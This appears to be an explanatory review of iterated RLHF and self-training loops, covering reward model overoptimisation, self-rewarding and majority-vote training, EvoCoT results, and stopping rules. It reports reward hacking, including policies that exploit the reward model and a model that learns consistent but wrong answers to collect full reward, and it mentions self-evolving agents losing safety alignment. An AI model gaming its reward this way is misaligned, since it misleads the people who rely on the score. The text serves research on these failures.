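In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A policy that optimises this score too hard finds answers that score highly but that people don't like. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeating the whole process reduces this problem, since each new reward model can learn from the latest policy's answers.

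They ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. A larger reward model, with seven billion parameters, supplied the preferences in place of people. After the first round, policies that had moved far from the initial one scored below zero on this larger model. In later rounds, the trained reward models matched the larger one more closely and the policies improved, but most methods gained little after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

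The best results came from pooling the preference data of all rounds and restarting the policy from its initial version each time. Pooling fits the earlier result that reusing old data can help retraining converge. When each round instead continued from the last policy, the policy moved further and further from its initial version. It overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average judge score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights improved the policy steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

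The outcome therefore depended on where each round began. Restarting prevents faults in the weights from accumulating, as it did in the experiments of Roe and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues note that it also limits how much the policy can build on earlier rounds. Four rounds with simulated preferences are too few to show what the process would eventually do.

### Models trained on their own judgements

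Some methods remove the human judge. In self-rewarding training, a model writes answers and scores them, so the policy and its standard of judgement change together. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the initial model's influence to shrink over the rounds. In the early rounds, the model reinforces answers it is already confident in, which makes its behaviour more stable, and it can then learn efficiently even if it started badly. Reinforcing confident answers is desirable if they are mostly right.

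In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model answered each mathematics question several times and was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the reward jumped while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed, because the model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. A policy that always gives the same answer to a question earns the full reward even if every answer is wrong, so training on this reward does not correct it.

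The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) warns that the way training optimises a model can alone make the model worse during self-training, even when the judge's reward is sound.

Methods that use outside answers also stop producing gains. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models received questions with their correct answers, generated the reasoning that connects them, and trained on it for up to three iterations. The average score of R1-Qwen-1.5B rose from 63.6 to 66.7 after two iterations and did not improve in the third. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.2 to 53.5, then fell to 52.9. Llama3.1-8B improved slightly at first but fell to 19.3 in the third iteration, possibly because it could not write good enough reasoning to learn from.

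*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists several other studies in which gains stalled or reversed over many rounds. In one, stopping early recovered part of the lost accuracy. In another, an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety alignment, which a mathematics or programming score would not show.

Developers often run these loops for a fixed number of rounds, regardless of the results. In an example from *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash's performance on a question-answering test rose for a few rounds and then levelled off, but the loop continued to round 40. A stopping rule would have ended the run at round 4 and selected the system from round 1, which did about as well on unseen questions.
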